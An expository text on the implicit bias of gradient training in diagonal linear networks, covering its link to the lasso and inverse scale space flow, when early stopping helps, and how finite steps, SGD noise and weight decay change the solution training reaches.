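Osher and colleagues derived the inverse scale space flow by differentiating the lasso's optimality conditions, so averaging the flow's path should lead back to the lasso. It often does. Write β̄(t) for the average of β from time 0 to t. The loss gradient is a linear function of β plus a constant, so the average gradient along the path equals the gradient at the average position. Adding up the flow equation therefore gives

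p(t) = tXᵀ(y − Xβ̄(t))

The lasso solution β̂ at λ = 1/t satisfies the same equation, where p must also be a subgradient of the ℓ1 norm at β̂. In the flow, p(t) is a subgradient at the current position β(t). If p(t) is also a subgradient at the average β̄(t), then β̄(t) solves the lasso problem.

In the running example, β₁ is 0 until t = 1/4 and 1 afterwards, so its average from time 0 to any later time t is 1 − 1/(4t). The lasso condition for the first coefficient is 4(1 − β₁) = 1/t, which gives the same value. The averaged path and the lasso solution also both have β₂ = 0.

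This agreement fails in the example where a coefficient switches off. At t = 10, the current coefficients are (0, 1.6) and their average over time is about (0.033, 0.533). The first average is positive because β₁ was 0.2 for a while. But p₁ has fallen to 0.6, and a positive coefficient requires p₁ = 1, so the average differs from the lasso solution at λ = 0.1, which is (0, 0.6).

The lasso objective is only slightly higher at the average (0.123) than at the lasso solution (0.122). The mismatch ends at t = 25, when the negative values of β₁ have cancelled its earlier positive ones. From then on, the average again equals the lasso solution exactly.

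*Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path* (Berthier, 2026) proves the link between the average and the lasso for diagonal networks when each coefficient of tβ̂(t) moves in only one direction as t grows. At every accelerated time t, the lasso objective at the network's average position then converges to its minimum as the initial weights go to zero. The condition always holds for uncorrelated inputs, but it fails in the two-coefficient example, where tβ̂₁ rises to 1/3 at t = 20/3 and then falls back to zero.

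The lasso can have several solutions, so the theorem is about the value of the objective and does not determine which solution the average position approaches. The theorem also covers weight decay, an explicit penalty on the squared weights. If the weight decay amounts to a lasso penalty of strength λ, the average position solves the lasso problem with a total penalty of λ + 1/t.

Berthier proves a weaker bound for when the condition fails. The excess in the lasso objective is at most a constant times a quantity that measures how much tβ̂ has moved backwards. The bound is zero if tβ̂ has never moved backwards, and otherwise shrinks as t grows after the backward movement ends. But the constant depends on the data and has no explicit value, so the bound cannot show that the error is small on a given problem.

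Berthier's simulations suggest that it often is. Of 1,000 random problems with three examples and four coefficients, 76% met the condition. In the four runs shown, two of which violated it, the network's average had a lasso objective less than 4% above the minimum. The gap was about ten times smaller in the runs that met the condition. These problems are very small, and the percentage could differ in high dimensions.

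Earlier researchers noticed that the training path of a diagonal network resembles the lasso path but differs from it in several ways. Berthier attributes the differences to comparing the lasso with the current coefficients instead of the average.

### Other starting points and deeper networks

In a two-layer diagonal network, the limit doesn't depend on the relative sizes of the initial weights unless their ratios become extreme as α shrinks. If one coefficient's weights start twice as large as another's, its wait is shorter by ln 2 divided by the gradient g. This difference is constant, so it is negligible compared with ln(1/α)/g when α is small. But if some weights start at α and others at α², the second group's wait is twice as long for the same gradient, and the limit is a weighted ℓ1 norm.

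The relative sizes of the initial weights do matter in deeper networks. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*, analyse networks in which each coefficient is a product of three or more weights. They describe the wait as a distance, which depends on the coefficient's initial weights, divided by a speed, which is the size of the loss gradient. With three weights per coefficient, the wait is inversely proportional to the size of the initial weights.

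The limiting path still consists of plateaus and jumps, but each coefficient now has one threshold for becoming positive and another for becoming negative. Training ends at the exact fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm weighted by these thresholds. Suppose the three weights of a coefficient all start positive, in the proportions 1 : 1 : 0.5. Zhao and colleagues' formula then gives a threshold twice as high for negative values as for positive ones. The initial weights can therefore bias training toward one sign even though they are all vanishingly small.

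Training can also start from coefficients that are not near zero, as when someone fine-tunes a model already trained on another task. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) keeps the initial coefficients fixed and lets the difference uᵢ² − vᵢ² go to zero. This again gives an inverse scale space flow, but pᵢ starts at 1 for every initially positive coefficient and at −1 for every initially negative one. These coefficients have already reached the threshold, so the flow starts by refitting them.

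Suppose we start the running example at (0, 0.5), so p = (0, 1). The flow immediately refits the second coefficient and reaches the exact fit (0, 2), where it stays. The same thing happens from (0, 0.001), because only the sign of the initial coefficient matters. From (0, −0.5), the second coefficient can be nonzero only if it is negative, which does not help the fit, so it drops to zero. At t = 1/4 the flow jumps to (1, 0), just as it does when started at zero.

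In the penalty that determines which exact fit training selects, an inherited coefficient adds nothing if it keeps its sign, while a new coefficient adds its absolute value. A coefficient that reverses its inherited sign adds twice its new absolute value, because pᵢ has to move from one end of its range to the other.

Inheriting the right coefficients can greatly reduce the data needed. Suppose the true solution has s nonzero coefficients out of d, and pretraining has found all but m of them, with the correct signs, and made no others nonzero. For Gaussian inputs without noise, Declèves and colleagues prove that on the order of s + m log d examples are enough to recover the solution exactly. With s = 20 and d = 10,000, this is about 38 examples if m = 2 and about 204 if no coefficients are inherited (m = 20), ignoring constants.

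### Why starting near a boundary produces steps

*Incremental Learning in Mirror Flows* (Berthier and Pillaud-Vivien, 2026) shows that stepwise learning occurs in a broad class of mirror flows, not only those that come from products of weights, when the flow starts near the boundary of the region where its potential is finite.

Their simplest example is the logistic equation, dx/dt = x(1 − x). This is a mirror flow for the loss ½(x − 1)² and the potential x ln x − x, whose domain is x ≥ 0. The gradient of the potential is w = ln x, so the flow is

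dw/dt = 1 − x

Suppose x starts at a small value ε. Then w starts at −ln(1/ε), far below zero, and rises at a rate of about 1 while x is tiny. So w takes a time of about ln(1/ε) to get close to zero, and x stays tiny until then. For ε = 10⁻¹⁰, x goes from 1% to 99% of its final value between times 18.4 and 27.6. If we divide time by ln(1/ε), this is the interval from 0.80 to 1.20. For ε = 10⁻¹⁰⁰, it is the interval from 0.98 to 1.02. In the limit as ε goes to 0, x is 0 until rescaled time 1 and then jumps to 1.

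The general theorem covers quadratic losses and potentials that meet some technical conditions. Let w be the gradient of the potential and μ its length at the start of training, which goes to infinity as the starting point approaches the boundary. Berthier and Pillaud-Vivien divide both w and time by μ. This also divides the potential by μ, so in the limit the potential is zero everywhere in its domain and infinite outside, and depends only on the domain's shape.

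The rescaled w then determines which points are available at each moment, namely the points x in the domain where the inner product ⟨w, x⟩ is largest. The flow sits at an available point with the lowest loss. The set of available points can change suddenly even though w moves continuously. In the logistic example, x = 0 is the only available point while w is negative, because wx is largest there. When w reaches 0, wx is zero for every x, so every x ≥ 0 becomes available at once and the flow jumps to the minimum of the loss.

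The theorem also applies to probabilities, which must be nonnegative and add up to one. If training starts with almost all the probability on one outcome, the other outcomes become available one after another, each when its entry of w catches up with the largest entry.

Diagonal networks need an extra step, because the hyperbolic entropy is finite everywhere and so its domain has no boundary. Berthier and Pillaud-Vivien split each coefficient into two nonnegative parts:

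βᵢ = ((uᵢ + vᵢ)/2)² − ((uᵢ − vᵢ)/2)²

Each part starts at α²/2, close to the boundary at zero, and together the parts follow a mirror flow with the same kind of potential as in the logistic example. The theorem then gives the inverse scale space flow for the coefficients. This proof doesn't need the columns of X to be in general position, but it gives a weaker form of convergence. The loss and its gradient converge on average over time, but not necessarily at every moment between jumps.

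In a matrix version of the flow, the rank increases in jumps, but the matrix also keeps changing between them. Gradient descent on a factorised matrix also increases the rank in successive steps, but it is not equivalent to this flow. Berthier and Pillaud-Vivien therefore advise caution in extending results from diagonal networks to matrix factorisation or other architectures.

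## When does stopping early improve predictions?

In the limit of small initial weights, a diagonal network activates inputs one after another until it fits the training data exactly. Training to the end is the right choice if the targets contain no noise and the optimiser's geometry suits the true coefficients. If the targets are noisy, the later part of training mostly fits noise, so stopping earlier can improve predictions.

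### Signal first, then noise

With clean data and enough examples, the fine-tuned diagonal network of Declèves and colleagues recovers the true coefficients exactly when trained to the end, even if pretraining made some irrelevant coefficients nonzero. Stopping earlier may leave those coefficients nonzero.

The least-squares risk formula for gradient flow shows what noise changes. Take a direction with eigenvalue s in which the true coefficient vector has component b, and let the noise variance be σ². The risk is lowest when the flow has fitted the fraction

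b²s/(b²s + σ²)

of that component, which happens at t = ln(1 + b²s/σ²)/s. Without noise the best fraction is 1 and the best time is infinite. With σ² = 1 and b = 3, the flow should fit 99% of a direction with s = 10 but only 47% of one with s = 0.1. It reaches these fractions at t = 0.45 and t = 6.4, so a single stopping time has to be a compromise.

Very late in training, only the slowest direction is still moving, and any noise makes its risk rise. On noisy data, some finite stopping time therefore always gives a lower expected coefficient error than running gradient flow to the end. But the gain can be negligible, and the argument doesn't apply to other geometries.

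### Sparse regression with noisy targets

The recovery theorem of Osher and colleagues covers the inverse scale space flow, which a diagonal network follows only in the limit. In 2019, two groups independently proved similar results for gradient descent with finite steps and small but nonzero initial weights. Both assume y = Xβ* + noise, where the noise has standard deviation σ and k of the d coefficients in β* are nonzero. Both also assume the restricted isometry property, which requires ‖Xβ‖²/n to be close to ‖β‖² for every sufficiently sparse β, so the inputs in any small group are nearly uncorrelated with one another.

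In *Implicit Regularization for Optimal Sparse Recovery*, Vaškevičius, Kanade and Rebeschini (2019) write each coefficient as u² − v² and start all weights at α. At a suitable stopping time, the squared error ‖β − β*‖² is of order kσ² log d / n, which is the best possible worst-case rate when k is much smaller than d. If every nonzero true coefficient is larger than roughly σ√(log d / n), the error improves to order kσ² log k / n, which no longer depends on the number of inputs. With k = 25 and d = 10,000, the improved rate is about a third of the worst-case rate, ignoring constants. The lasso doesn't improve in the same way because its penalty must be strong enough to suppress the noise in all d inputs, and it shrinks the relevant coefficients by a similar amount.

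The method works because small coefficients grow exponentially. Suppose the loss gradient for an irrelevant input, which comes from noise, is half as large as the gradient for a relevant one. When the relevant coefficient reaches full size, the irrelevant one is still of order α. If the noise gradient stays the same, the irrelevant coefficient takes about as long again to become large. Stopping well within this interval gives a nearly sparse solution.

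The proof by Vaškevičius and colleagues requires a stricter form of restricted isometry than the lasso does. For Gaussian inputs, this condition takes on the order of k² log(d/k) examples, compared with k log(d/k) for the best methods. Their simulations suggest that the algorithm itself doesn't need the extra factor of k. In other simulations, with 500 examples and 10,000 inputs, they chose the stopping time on validation data but gave the lasso an advantage by using the true coefficients to choose its penalty. Once the relevant coefficients were well above the noise, the stopped network was more accurate than the lasso and about as accurate as least squares on the relevant inputs alone.

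Zhao, Yang and He (2019), in *Implicit Regularization via Hadamard Product Over-Parametrization in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, use β = u ∘ v and treat strong and weak coefficients separately. If k₁ of the nonzero coefficients are strong and k₂ are weak, the squared error is of order

σ²(k₁ + k₂ log d)/n

The factor log d applies only to the weak coefficients. The theorem requires a gap between the groups, with weak coefficients at most 2σ√(log d / n) in size and strong ones at least log d times that limit.

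Zhao and colleagues also ran simulations with 200 examples and 500 or 2,000 inputs, four of them relevant. In all eight settings, the stopped network had the lowest median error in the coefficients. The lasso's error was 6 to 15 times higher than the network's. SCAD and MCP are nonconvex penalties that shrink large coefficients less than the lasso does, and the better of the two had an error 16% to 40% higher than the network's. Prediction errors differed much less: the lasso's were 5% to 10% higher than the network's, and those of SCAD and MCP were about the same as the network's. The noise alone had a standard deviation of 0.636, and the network's prediction errors were between 0.634 and 0.651, so there was little left to improve.

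### How depth widens the stopping window

*Implicit Sparse Regularization* (Li, Hegde and colleagues, 2021) extends this analysis to β = u^N − v^N, where N is the depth of the diagonal network. It assumes that no two inputs are strongly correlated, which is easy to check on real data, instead of assuming restricted isometry. The largest correlation must be at most of order 1/(kr), where r is the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero true coefficient. The error is again of order kσ² log d / n at every depth.

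Li and colleagues prove that, for fixed α and step size, the guaranteed window for stopping at a good solution gets longer as the depth N increases. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose β = u^N, where u starts at 0.01, and the loss gradient stays at size 1 for a relevant coefficient and ½ for an irrelevant one.

| Depth N | Time until the relevant coefficient reaches 1 | Time until the irrelevant coefficient reaches 1 | Irrelevant coefficient when the relevant one reaches 1 |
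|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 33 | 66 | 0.000008 |
| 4 | 1,250 | 2,500 | 0.00000004 |

The window grows from 2.3 to 1,250 units of time, but the wait before it grows just as much, so the longer window doesn't itself help someone who can choose the stopping time only to within 10%. The last column shows a more useful effect. By the time the relevant coefficient is large, the irrelevant one has grown 100-fold from its starting value at N = 2, but only 8-fold at N = 3 and 4-fold at N = 4. Deeper networks can therefore start from larger coefficients. In one simulation, Li and colleagues started the powers u^N and v^N at 0.002. Gradient descent failed to recover the true coefficients at N = 2 but succeeded in deeper networks. Deeper networks take longer to train, however, because small weights grow more slowly and the step size has to shrink like 1/N².

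### Classifiers that keep growing

Training with squared error ends at a finite set of coefficients, but training a classifier with the logistic loss may not. Let each label yᵢ be 1 or −1, and define the margin of an example as mᵢ = yᵢ(xᵢ·β), which is positive if the classifier gets the label right. The logistic loss of an example is ln(1 + e^(−mᵢ)). The data are linearly separable if some β gives every example a positive margin, as is typical when the model is overparameterised. Doubling such a β doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimum and gradient descent increases ‖β‖ forever.

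The growth is slow. For a single example with input 1 and label 1, gradient flow from zero reaches β ≈ 6.9 at t = 1,000 and only 13.8 at t = 1,000,000. Meanwhile, the direction β/‖β‖ converges to the maximum-margin direction, the unit vector that makes the smallest margin as large as possible.

This happens because an example with a large margin m contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to e^(−m). If two examples have margins 10 and 12, the first counts 7 times as much as the second. After β doubles, the margins are 20 and 24, and the first counts 55 times as much. Eventually, only the examples with the smallest margins affect the direction.

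The growth of ‖β‖ harms predictions when labels are noisy. A logistic model predicts label 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x·β)). If 80% of the cases with input x have label 1, x·β should be about 1.39. As ‖β‖ grows, the predicted probability goes to 0 or 1 instead, and the loss on cases with the other label grows without bound.

*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) analyses problems with Gaussian inputs and labels generated by a logistic model with true coefficients β*. For every such problem, there is a stopping time at which the expected logistic loss on new data approaches the best possible value as the number of examples grows. The stopped model is also calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities approach the true ones. If training continues forever on separable data, the expected loss goes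 to infinity, and the average squared error of the predicted probabilities stays above a positive constant.

Rescaling β would fix its length but not its direction, so Wu and colleagues also compare how often the classifiers choose the wrong label. They study problems in which β* involves few directions and the inputs vary in about n log n directions. Every classifier that fits all the training labels, including the maximum-margin solution, then has an error rate that exceeds the best possible rate by at least a constant times 1/√(log n). Such a classifier needs a number of examples exponential in 1/ε² to reduce this excess to ε, while the stopped model needs only polynomially many.

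The stopping time in these theorems depends on the truth. Training stops when its loss first falls to the training loss of β*, or of a truncated version of it. The results are therefore about a perfectly tuned stopping time. The proof uses an inequality that holds for any comparison vector β′ when gradient descent starts at zero with a small enough step size η. Here L is the average logistic loss:

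‖βₜ − β′‖²/(2ηt) + L(βₜ) ≤ L(β′) + ‖β′‖²/(2ηt)

As long as βₜ has a higher training loss than β′, its distance from β′ is at most ‖β′‖. Stopping when the two losses are equal therefore gives a solution that fits the training data as well as β′ and has at most twice its norm.

The same inequality links early stopping to an ℓ2 penalty. Let β′ be the minimiser of L(β) + ½λ‖β‖² with λ = 1/(ηt). Because β′ is optimal for the penalised problem, the inequality implies that

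‖βₜ − β′‖ ≤ ‖βₜ‖/√2

It follows that the norm of the stopped solution is between 0.585 and 3.415 times that of the penalised one, and that the angle between them is at most 45 degrees. These bounds hold at every t and for any smooth convex loss, but they are looser than the least-squares results. They allow the stopped classifier to have three times the norm of the penalised one, and it would then predict much more extreme probabilities.

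On separable data, the angle between the two paths goes to zero as training continues, since both approach the maximum-margin direction. The distance between them can also go to zero if the examples that determine the maximum margin span the same space as the whole training set. Without this condition, the distance can grow without bound. Wu and colleagues prove this for a dataset with two examples, although their lower bound on the distance grows very slowly, like ln ln ‖βₜ‖.

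Stopping early also works for some nonlinear classifiers. *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent* (Ji, Li and Telgarsky, 2021) studies networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Only the weights into that layer are trained. For any noisy distribution with bounded inputs, the stopped network approaches the best possible loss, error rate and calibration as the data, width and training time grow. The guarantee requires very wide networks. Getting within ε of the best loss takes a width of order 1/ε⁸ if the right distance from the initial weights is known in advance, and 1/ε^(40/3) otherwise. The paper also shows that when the input is a single number, any rule that fits every noisy label and varies little between neighbouring examples cannot reach the best error rate, but it does not prove that stopping is necessary.

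### When a longer run is harmless or better

Early stopping improves predictions little under benign overfitting, where an exact fit to noisy data still predicts well. Suppose there are 100 examples, one useful input with variance 1 and a true coefficient of 1, 100,000 irrelevant inputs with variance 0.00001 each, and noise with variance 1. The minimum-ℓ2 solution fits the noise using each example's nearly unique pattern of irrelevant inputs. A new example's pattern barely resembles these, so the fitted noise adds only about 100/100,000 = 0.001 to the squared prediction error. The error in the useful coefficient adds about 0.01, so avoiding the 0.001 by stopping early would hardly improve predictions.

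With only 1,000 irrelevant inputs and the same total variance, the absorbed noise would add about 0.1. Benign overfitting therefore requires many more weak directions than examples. Wu and colleagues prove that exact fits do badly in certain classification problems, which have only about log n times as many directions as examples.

Test error can also rise and then fall again during training, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent. It occurs in least squares if an important part of the signal lies in a slow direction. Let the noise variance be 1, and measure the error in predicting the noiseless targets at the training inputs. A direction with eigenvalue 10 contributes 20 to the initial error, five directions with eigenvalue 1 contain only noise, and a direction with eigenvalue 0.01 contributes 10. The expected error then changes as follows:

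| Time | What gradient flow has fitted | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 30 |
| 0.25 | Most of the fast signal | 11.2 |
| 4 | The fast signal and most of the noise in the middle directions | 15.1 |
| 240 | Most of the slow signal as well | 6.9 |
| End of training | Everything | 7.0 |

Someone who stopped at the first rise in error would settle for 11.2. Here, even the end of training is much better than that.

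In grokking, a more extreme case, a model fits its training data almost perfectly but predicts poorly on new data for many more steps, and then its test error drops sharply. Researchers first observed this in small networks trained on tasks such as modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock.

One explanation is that a weak penalty keeps changing the coefficients after the model has fitted the data. In the running example, gradient flow from (0, 1) reaches a near-exact fit at about (0.4, 1.2) by t = 1. If we add a ridge penalty with λ = 0.001, the coefficients then drift along the line of exact fits towards (0.8, 0.4), and are only halfway there at t ≈ 690. If the true coefficients are (0.8, 0.4), the test error stays high long after the training error has almost vanished.

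Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, instead ask when the last small reduction in training error greatly improves the coefficients. They minimise the unsquared error ‖Xβ − y‖ plus a penalty on the ℓr norm, (Σ|βᵢ|^r)^(1/r). With this loss, the solution fits the data exactly once the penalty's weight falls below a positive threshold. They compare solutions just above the threshold with the exact fit, for Gaussian inputs, in the limit where the numbers of examples and inputs grow in proportion.

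| Norm | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | At a critical number of examples, the coefficient error falls infinitely faster than the training error | A slightly inexact fit is better |
| ℓr with r strictly between 1 and 2 | The exact fit is better if the signal is sparse enough and examples are scarce enough | The same holds |
| ℓ2 | No difference to first order | A slightly inexact fit is better |

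In the middle row, the last step towards an exact fit helps more as r gets closer to 1 and as the signal becomes sparser. Whether stopping early is worthwhile therefore depends on the norm and the structure of the signal as well as on the noise. If the true coefficients follow a Gaussian distribution, and so are not sparse, the exact fit is worse than stopping early for every r from 1 up to 2.

Models with similarly small training errors can also differ greatly. For noiseless sparse problems with far more inputs than examples, Kur and colleagues construct a family of norms that mix the ℓ1 norm with the largest absolute coefficient. The method recovers the true coefficients on one side of a threshold in the mix, but on the other side its estimates are as inaccurate as setting every coefficient to zero. The training error is practically zero in both cases.

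In diagonal networks, smaller initial weights and sparser targets gave larger late improvements, as the theory predicts. Kur and colleagues also trained transformers, the architecture behind most language models, on modular arithmetic. The late improvement was larger when they scaled the model's outputs down, which moves training towards the rich regime. This result agrees with the theory only qualitatively, since nobody has identified the norm that a transformer minimises. The theory compares penalised solutions rather than following training over time, so it predicts how much a model can still improve but not how long that takes.

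### Choosing the stopping time

Zhao and colleagues describe two versions of the usual rule based on held-out data: stop when the held-out error first rises, or train for a fixed maximum time and keep the iterate with the lowest error. The first version can stop too early, as the double descent example shows. To avoid losing training data, they also use cross-validation, which repeats the procedure with different parts of the data held out, chooses the number of steps with the lowest total error, and then trains on all the data for that many steps.

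In their simulations, they found cross-validation more reliable than Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which needs no held-out data. That estimate adds a correction to the training error, based on the noise variance and on how flexible the fitted model has become. The exact stopping step may not matter much when the signal is strong. In one of their examples, the coefficient error stayed low from about step 200 to step 1,000.

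If the noise level is known, the discrepancy principle gives a stopping rule that needs no held-out data. Training stops when the misfit ‖Xβ − y‖ falls to the size of the noise, which is about 22.4 for 500 examples with a noise standard deviation of 1. Burger and colleagues justify the rule for inverse scale space flows by extending the guarantee for Bregman iteration to continuous time. The Bregman distance to the noise-free image may continue to fall after the misfit reaches the noise level, so the rule can stop too soon. The rule also cannot compensate for an unsuitable potential. The guarantee holds even for J(β) = ½‖β‖², although the flow does not denoise with this potential.

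Declèves and colleagues propose a stopping rule for fine-tuning diagonal networks. Before each jump in the limiting path, they check the coefficient that is about to become nonzero. Training continues if pretraining had already made that coefficient nonzero, or if the loss gradient for it is larger than noise could plausibly produce. Otherwise, training stops. The size of the gradient matters because a coefficient can reach its threshold by accumulating a small gradient over a long time.

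With high probability, the stopped network then includes every relevant input and no new irrelevant ones. The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs, true coefficients of similar size and moderate noise. Let m be the number of relevant coefficients that pretraining missed or gave the wrong sign, and f the number of irrelevant ones it made nonzero. The number of examples required is of order

k + f + m² + mf + m log d

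With k = 20, d = 10,000, m = 2 and f = 0, this is about 42, ignoring constants. If pretraining found none of the relevant inputs, so m = 20, it is about 604. Declèves and colleagues suspect that the terms m² and mf come from their proof and are unnecessary.

The rule is limited in practice because its threshold depends on the noise level and on an upper bound for m + f, which users would have to supply. Irrelevant coefficients inherited from pretraining may also survive, because the flow does not penalise them if they keep their sign. A lasso with a smaller but nonzero penalty on the inherited coefficients can remove the irrelevant ones.

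### Language models trained on repeated data

Developers of language models usually train on each piece of text about once, so the models have little chance to overfit. As new text becomes scarce, researchers have started to study training for many epochs, or passes through the same data. During such training, validation loss typically falls and then rises, while training loss keeps falling.

The best number of epochs varies widely. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), validation loss was lowest after roughly 9 to 14 epochs for a fixed model size, and larger models reached their minimum sooner. The baseline model in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reached its minimum at epoch 16, and its loss then rose for the rest of a 100-epoch run. In *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026),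 models with 134 and 336 million parameters were trained on a Korean corpus of only 7.4 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and were best after about five epochs. By epoch 32, the larger model's loss had risen from 4.89 to 7.61. That experiment used a single random seed.

Changes to training can delay the minimum in validation loss. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) combined smaller batches with a recipe tuned for repetition, which included stronger regularisation. This moved the best checkpoint from epoch 20 to 32 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and from epoch 112 to 240 for one with 153 million. The longer runs also reached a lower validation loss. On the Korean corpus, replacing some training tokens with random ones reduced the late rise in loss from 2.73 to 2.04 for the larger model and from 2.83 to 1.58 for the smaller one. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch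 Pretraining*, averaging the predictions of several models also reduced the late rise. For the same computation, four averaged models had a loss 0.16 lower than one model of twice the width.

Whether a model overfits also depends on its training task. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) mixed ordinary next-token prediction with masked diffusion, in which the model fills in randomly hidden tokens. No mixture overfitted when the data was repeated four times. At 128 repetitions, mixtures with a high share of next-token prediction overfitted, and a larger share of masked diffusion prevented this. But masked diffusion may only delay overfitting. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found in 24,000 training runs of diffusion language models that validation loss eventually rose for every model size and amount of data, although it rose later with more unique data.

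Training for the largest models is likely to run out of budget long before they overfit. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* estimates by extrapolation that a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion unique tokens could need more than 20 years of training to get close to its best stopping point.

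## What do large steps, noise and newer optimisers change?

The theory of gradient flow and mirror flow assumes infinitely small steps and exact gradients. In practice, people train with finite steps, estimate gradients from small batches, often penalise large weights, and usually replace gradient descent with an optimiser such as Adam or Muon. Each of these can change which exact fit training reaches, even with the same data and model.

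### Finite steps shrink the starting scale

In a diagonal network with β = u ∘ v, gradient flow keeps uᵢ² − vᵢ² at its initial value of 2α², and this constant determines how strongly the potential favours sparse solutions. A step of gradient descent changes uᵢ to uᵢ − zᵢvᵢ and vᵢ to vᵢ − zᵢuᵢ, where zᵢ is the step size η times the loss gradient ∂L/∂βᵢ. This multiplies uᵢ² − vᵢ² by 1 − zᵢ², so each coefficient ends up with its own effective value of α², usually smaller than the initial one.

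Even, Pesme and colleagues (2023), in *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks*, proved that these effective values determine where training ends. Under mild conditions, if gradient descent converges to an exact fit, that fit minimises the Bregman distance for the hyperbolic entropy with the new values of α², measured from a slightly shifted starting point.

A smaller α² for every coefficient favours sparser solutions. But finite steps shrink α² more for coefficients with larger gradients, and a coefficient with a smaller α² than the others is penalised more heavily. Since relevant inputs often have the largest gradients, finite steps can make the solution denser.

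This happens in the running example with α = 0.1 and η = 0.1. Both coefficients start with α² = 0.01. By the end of training, the effective value of α² is 0.0033 for the first coefficient and 0.0077 for the second.

| Case | Exact fit |
|---|---|
| Gradient flow, α² = 0.01 for both | (0.965, 0.069) |
| If α² fell to 0.0033 for both | (0.980, 0.040) |
| With 0.0033 and 0.0077, but no shift in the starting point | (0.954, 0.092) |
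| Gradient descent with η = 0.1 | (0.958, 0.083) |

The last two rows differ because of the shifted starting point. *Mind the Drift* (Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) calls the effect of this shift the drift, and the logarithmic reduction in α² the gain. Each step adds about zᵢ² to the gain and about ⅔zᵢ³ to the drift, so the gain grows whatever the sign of the gradient, while the direction of the drift depends on that sign. If a coefficient's gradient keeps pushing it upwards, the drift lowers the penalty on positive values of that coefficient. In the example, the drift mostly helps the first coefficient and offsets part of the gain.

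### When the steps overshoot

Near a minimum with curvature c, a gradient step of size η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηc. If c exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. During neural network training, the largest curvature of the loss, called the sharpness, often rises to about 2/η and then stays near that value while the loss oscillates. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

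Sanyal and colleagues prove that the drift builds up while each gradient keeps its sign, but nearly cancels when successive gradients are almost opposite. The gain grows in both cases, so oscillation can remove the drift that was offsetting it and protecting the sparse solution.

They illustrate this with two examples and three inputs, where both a sparse solution, (0, 0, 3.1), and a denser one, (2.19, 2.19, 0), fit exactly. Gradient descent ended closer to the sparse solution with a step size of 0.3 than with 0.4. (They divide the loss by the number of examples, so these steps are 0.15 and 0.2 in the notation used here.) This result is consistent with the stability limit 2/η, which is 6.7 for a step of 0.3 and 5 for 0.4. The sharpness is at least 6.2 at the sparse solution and 4.4 at the denser one, so gradient descent cannot settle at the sparse solution with the larger step.

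In a larger simulation, Sanyal and colleagues used 48 noiseless examples and 768 inputs, four of them relevant. They trained for 10,000 epochs, with a step size of 0.35 for the first 500 and 0.05 afterwards. Neither gradient descent nor SGD with batches of 12 recovered the true coefficients accurately. A modified update, which moves the gain towards coefficients with small gradients, came much closer. The proof that this update converges covers only small steps, so the evidence that it works with large ones is experimental.

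Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, extend the small-step theory to any number of layers. They treat gradient descent as mirror descent with a small error at each step. If the steps are small enough, training converges to the exact fit closest in Bregman distance to a perturbed starting point. The error vector that defines this perturbation is at most a constant times the largest step size. An earlier analysis needed exponentially small steps.

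When all coefficients are positive, their formula always gives smaller effective starting values. The correction at each step grows with the squared gradient and, in networks with more than two layers, with the current size of the coefficient, so it again mainly affects coefficients already in use. The step size covered by the guarantee shrinks as the network gets deeper or the initial weights get smaller, although experiments by Bartolomaeus and Rauhut suggest that larger steps also work.

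### Noise from small batches

SGD changes α² in the same way, but zᵢ comes from the gradient on a small batch. The average square of a noisy gradient is its squared mean plus its variance, so noise adds to the gain.

Suppose there are two training examples, both with target 1. A relevant input equals 1 in both, and an irrelevant input equals 1 in the first and −1 in the second. At the start of training, the average gradient is −1 for the relevant input and 0 for the irrelevant one, so full-batch gradient descent shrinks α² only for the relevant coefficient. If training uses one example at a time, the irrelevant gradient is −1 or 1, so the first step shrinks α² equally for both. The irrelevant coefficient's drift tends to cancel because its gradient changes sign, while the relevant coefficient's drift builds up in the right direction.

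Noise can therefore make the solution sparser than full-batch training would. Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021) proved such a benefit in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*. The effect depends on how the noise is spread over the inputs. If we doubled the relevant input in the example by changing its units, and left the target unchanged, its first gradient would double and its gain would roughly quadruple. The noise would then shrink α² unevenly and could favour a denser solution.

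The amount of noise also depends on how far training has progressed. At an exact fit, the gradient is zero on every example, so the noise disappears and the gain stops growing. Training that takes longer to reduce the loss has more time to accumulate gain. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut prove that SGD drives the loss to zero with probability one in diagonal networks of any depth with positive coefficients. The proof assumes that a nonnegative exact fit exists and that the steps are small enough for every batch.

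### What weight decay leaves behind

Weight decay adds ½λ(‖u‖² + ‖v‖²) to the loss of a diagonal network, which changes gradient flow to

du/dt = −v ∘ ∇L(β) − λu and dv/dt = −u ∘ ∇L(β) − λv

The difference uᵢ² − vᵢ² then decays as 2α²e^(−2λt). The coefficients still follow a mirror flow, but αe^(−λt) replaces α in the hyperbolic entropy, so the potential moves from the ℓ2 norm towards the ℓ1 norm during training. In *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow*, Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2025) prove a general version of this result for parameterisations and penalties that satisfy a commuting condition. If λ changes over time, its integral replaces λt.

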